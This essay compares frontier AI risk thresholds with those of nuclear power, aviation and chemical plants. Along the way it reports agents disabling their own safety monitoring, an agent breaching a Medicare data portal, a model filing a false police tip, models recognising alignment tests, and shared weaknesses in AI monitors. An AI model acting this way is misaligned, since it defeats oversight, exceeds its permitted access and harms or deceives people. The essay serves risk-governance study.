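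The leading AI developers do not set a maximum probability for a catastrophic accident. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. HSE's criterion for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it limits such accidents to no more than one in 5,000 years. OpenAI estimates probabilities for some dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, yet its rule for accepting a risk contains no maximum probability. Staff compare the model with tiers of capability, allow a safety margin and use "holistic judgment" to decide whether it has reached a new tier.

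Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a "strong argument" that, for example, small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It does not define "significantly". Some of its thresholds are numeric, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but they measure what models can do, not how likely harm is. Anthropic (2026) says its new Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

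The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets no numeric tolerance either and leaves each company to define its own tiers of acceptable risk. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it does not define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on a definition.

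*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. No developer stated a risk tolerance that combined severity with probability. Scores for justifying departures from industry norms were "almost universally 0%". A zero means that the developer's framework does not mention the subject, so almost all the developers gave no reasons for departing from those norms.

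The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and the evaluation covered only published documents, not companies' private practices. It also predates the current Anthropic and OpenAI documents. Even so, the lack of published explanation is a real difference from the older industries. The NRC spent six years publishing drafts and explaining its choices, and the FDA gave reasons for choosing one in a million, though they did not support that exact number.

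### Whether AI should adopt the targets

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI without settling them alone. They recommend working backwards from a tolerable risk to the abilities and safeguards that would keep a model within it. Suppose a regulator lets AI add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a certain attack, and analysts think ten groups a year will attempt one. If a capable model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, its safeguards must stop 99 per cent of them:

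10 per year × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year.

If 100 groups will try, the safeguards must stop 99.9 per cent of attempts. The capability threshold would then be the level of ability at which a model needs these safeguards.

A risk limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an exciting product, that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the estimate in the example changes tenfold depending on a guess about the number of attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and would give risk thresholds a larger role if estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

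Khlaaf and West argue that "AI technologists" have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that should be made through democratic deliberation, and use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker standards. They hold that military and other safety-critical systems must meet the thresholds already established for them, and that "foundation models are no exception". They also reject average human performance as a substitute standard, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

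Khlaaf and West's argument is strongest where AI replaces part of a regulated system. If a plant's safety function may fail only once in 1,000 demands, the neighbours need it to meet that limit whether a relay or a language model performs it. The argument gives less guidance when someone uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack, because no established threshold covers that case. The older thresholds are also only partly the product of the broad democratic deliberation that Khlaaf and West credit for them. The NRC held workshops and invited comments, but an expert committee proposed the core-melt figure, and the aviation figure depends on an assumption that regulators made for convenience.

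The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, accepts risk thresholds in principle. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls them "currently challenging to implement", because AI lacks historical data, may fail in unprecedented ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. It contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators could use "empirical data and well-understood failure modes". This is true of aviation today, but when regulators derived the one-in-a-billion target, they had no data on how many failure conditions could destroy an aircraft and assumed about a hundred. The Forum's members benefit from having no limit to meet, though this does not make their reasons wrong.

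These arguments came up again at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought nuclear and aviation representatives together with AI developers and researchers. The OECD's account of the session does not name the speakers. Some participants said that the risks of frontier AI are hard to estimate because it is new, changes constantly, has little incident data and serves many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it.

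### A fixed design and a defined use

The FAA approves an aircraft design for a known purpose, and a manufacturer needs approval to change the design. American reactors differed from plant to plant in 1980, but each had a fixed set of pumps and valves and a single purpose, producing electricity. Both industries therefore largely met this condition when regulators chose their targets.

The uses and failures of a frontier AI model are hard to define in advance. A developer can freeze one version of a model and test it, but customers can then connect that version to a laboratory's equipment or a company's bank account. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers must define both intended uses and foreseeable misuses before they can assess a risk, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can list and bound the ways a reactor may fail,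 whereas general-purpose models work in open-ended settings.

The thresholds for frontier AI also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. By contrast, the NRC's goals have not changed since 1986. Frequent revision makes sense while developers are still learning about the dangers, but it leaves outsiders little time to see whether a threshold works.

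Some uses of AI are much better defined than others. A developer that uses a model to write code inside the company controls the tools, knows the users and can log everything the model does. A risk estimate for that setting could be far more specific than one for a model with a billion users.

### Failure data

Nuclear regulators chose their target without enough accident data to show that reactors met it. By 1980, American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, and one core had already partly melted. Even 300 reactor-years without a melt would have supported a claim of no better than one melt in 100 reactor-years, but the advisory committee proposed a target of one in 10,000. A lack of accident data is therefore not a sufficient reason for AI regulators to delay setting targets.

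The committee did, however, have rough failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies, and the *Reactor Safety Study* had shown how to combine them into an estimate for the whole plant. Even then, the Commission decided in 1990 that the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The nuclear precedent supports setting a goal early and using it to guide research and rules, but not refusing a licence because a calculated number is slightly too high.

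For AI, the nearest equivalent to a pump's failure rate would be the rate at which a model misbehaves or a filter misses a dangerous request. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers mainly measure capabilities instead, which are inputs to a risk estimate. A score of 80 per cent on a biology test is not a rate of harm, and it does not show who will use the model or what they will attempt.

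Tests of behaviour come closer, but a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose testers run such a model 1,000 times and see no sabotage. If every run is representative of real use, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that sabotage occurs in no more than about 3 runs per 1,000. If only the 40 runs in which the model did not suspect a test are representative, that limit rises to about 70 per 1,000.

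The 96 per cent figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and a model might also suspect a test while doing real work. But testers would need to settle both points before treating the test results as a failure rate. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### Understood failure mechanisms

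Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees about particular failures. Aviation rules, for example, require that an aircraft survive any single failure.

AI developers would struggle to give a comparable guarantee. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well. Nobody designs the resulting parts individually, so developers have no blueprint for working out what happens when one part goes wrong. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can produce this half of the evidence for current models, so they want more research into AI systems whose properties engineers can prove.

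The older industries met this condition only in part. Engineers understood worn bearings and broken pipes well, but Three Mile Island showed how little they understood about operators who misread a plant. Aviation's calculations also leave out software errors. An AI model is more like software than a mechanical part, so following the same precedent would leave nearly the whole model out of the risk calculation. Developers also could not simply adopt aviation's software standard, because it requires them to trace code to written requirements, and no such requirements exist for a trained model's weights.

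Some researchers are adapting risk assessment for cases where less is known. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others in which assessors trace paths from a system's abilities to possible harms, record their assumptions, and assign each risk to a band instead of a single probability. The method makes the reasoning easier to check, but the bands still depend on whether the assessors found the important paths.

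### Independent safeguards

Developers use several layers of protection, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and monitoring what it does. As in a chemical plant, the layers protect less than they seem to if they share a weakness. Two independent monitors that each miss one dangerous action in 10 would together miss 1 in 100. If both are versions of the same model, and the second misses half of what the first misses, they would together miss 1 in 20.

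Developers also use AI to check AI. For example, Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. This may catch mistakes, but it is a weak independent check because the reviewer is from the same family as the models being assessed. The company's policy also says that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider whether those models have manipulated the evidence.

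A model can also disable its own safeguards. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. A calculation that multiplied the chance of misbehaviour by the monitor's ordinary failure rate would miss such cases, because the misbehaviour makes the monitor fail.

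A safeguard may also simply be switched off. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The company has since revised its February assessment of the risk. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the gap may have added little danger. But a filter's measured success rate doesn't apply while the filter is off. For this reason, aviation rules require manufacturers to limit how long a hidden failure can last.

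The older industries, too, often assumed that failures were independent with little evidence, as the FAA complained of manufacturers in 1982. AI differs mainly in that the system itself may undermine the safeguards meant to protect people from it.

### Prompt incident reporting

AI developers already have near misses to study. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. Anthropic raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing cases in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

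Some AI incidents were reported late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and other coverage describe a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, which the police called "unacceptable".

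The nuclear industry was no quicker to report incidents when its targets were under discussion. Operators at Three Mile Island received no effective warning about the near miss at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. In aviation, NASA's confidential reporting system began only in 1976, after British regulators had set the standard for Concorde. Late reporting is a good reason to improve incident reporting for AI, but the older industries chose numeric targets before they had good reporting systems.

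An AI incident is harder to turn into a probability than a nuclear one. NRC analysts can run a near miss through a plant's event trees and estimate the chance that it would have damaged the core. Nobody has a comparable model for estimating how close the Medicare breach came to a catastrophe. An earlier Anthropic report rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". When a company changes such wording after an incident, readers can tell that its concern has grown, but not whether the estimated risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold.

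### A regulator able to refuse

The NRC already had the power to refuse a licence when it adopted its safety goals, and the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft. American chemical plants are the exception, because federal rules set no limit on how often accidents may occur.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a reactor licence. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, but it does not approve each model before release. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. Violations will be harder to prove when a developer's framework is vague.

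Developers can withhold their own products. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause shows that a company can sometimes resist commercial pressure, but the company can also end the pause. Anthropic argues in its policy that one developer's caution may make the world less safe if careless rivals then set the pace. It wants third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which would be closer to the nuclear system than a single company's promises.

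Outside reviewers currently have much less power than a nuclear inspector. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report about misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They say Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions during its checks. They expect future reviews to have different terms. A nuclear regulator can inspect the plant as well as the paperwork, and a company can't block its findings.

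### An extinction estimate beside a public limit

Some AI researchers state a personal probability of human extinction, which readers may compare with the risk limits in other industries. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (September 2026), adds that the estimate covers the next decade and that Hubinger considers current models low-risk.

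If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years gives a yearly risk p such that

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9, so p ≈ 0.0105, or about 1 in 100.

Extinction would kill everyone, so this estimate is also each person's yearly risk of death from AI. It is about 100 times the British limit for a member of the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year, and about 10,000 times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

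Even a large error in the estimate would not close the gap. If Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, the yearly risk is still about 1 in 1,000, the most that HSE would tolerate for workers in dangerous jobs. The British limit applies to one industrial plant, whereas the estimate covers every AI developer in the world, but dividing the risk equally among five developers would still leave each about 20 times over the limit. The comparison does not show that the estimate is right, but anyone who accepts the estimate must conclude that AI fails the standard Britain applies to a chemical plant.

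A personal estimate also differs in kind from a calculated core damage frequency. A reactor analyst multiplies and adds separate rates, and a critic can dispute one of them, such as how often a pump fails, and recalculate the total. Some of those rates are also judgements, but the critic can see them. Hubinger's 10 per cent is one well-informed person's degree of belief after weighing many arguments. Another researcher could reach 1 per cent from the same evidence without either of them making an arithmetic error.

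The estimate also depends on decisions that people have not yet made. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to treating AI as if it had a fixed probability of disaster, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends heavily on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. A reactor's risk also depends on its owner's choices, but its analysts assume a particular design and maintenance schedule. A forecast about AI has to include a guess about future safeguards and laws, and the forecast may lead governments to change them. The risk also need not be spread evenly over the decade. If the whole 10 per cent falls in the last five years, the yearly risk is zero for the first five years and then about 1 in 50.

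Experience will do little to show which estimate of the risk is right. If one person puts the risk that humanity won't survive the decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, ten years of survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11, the ratio of 99.9 per cent to 90 per cent. An operator whose reactor misses its target can look for the accident sequence that adds most to the total risk and fix it, but a developer with only a single figure of 10 per cent can't tell what to fix first.
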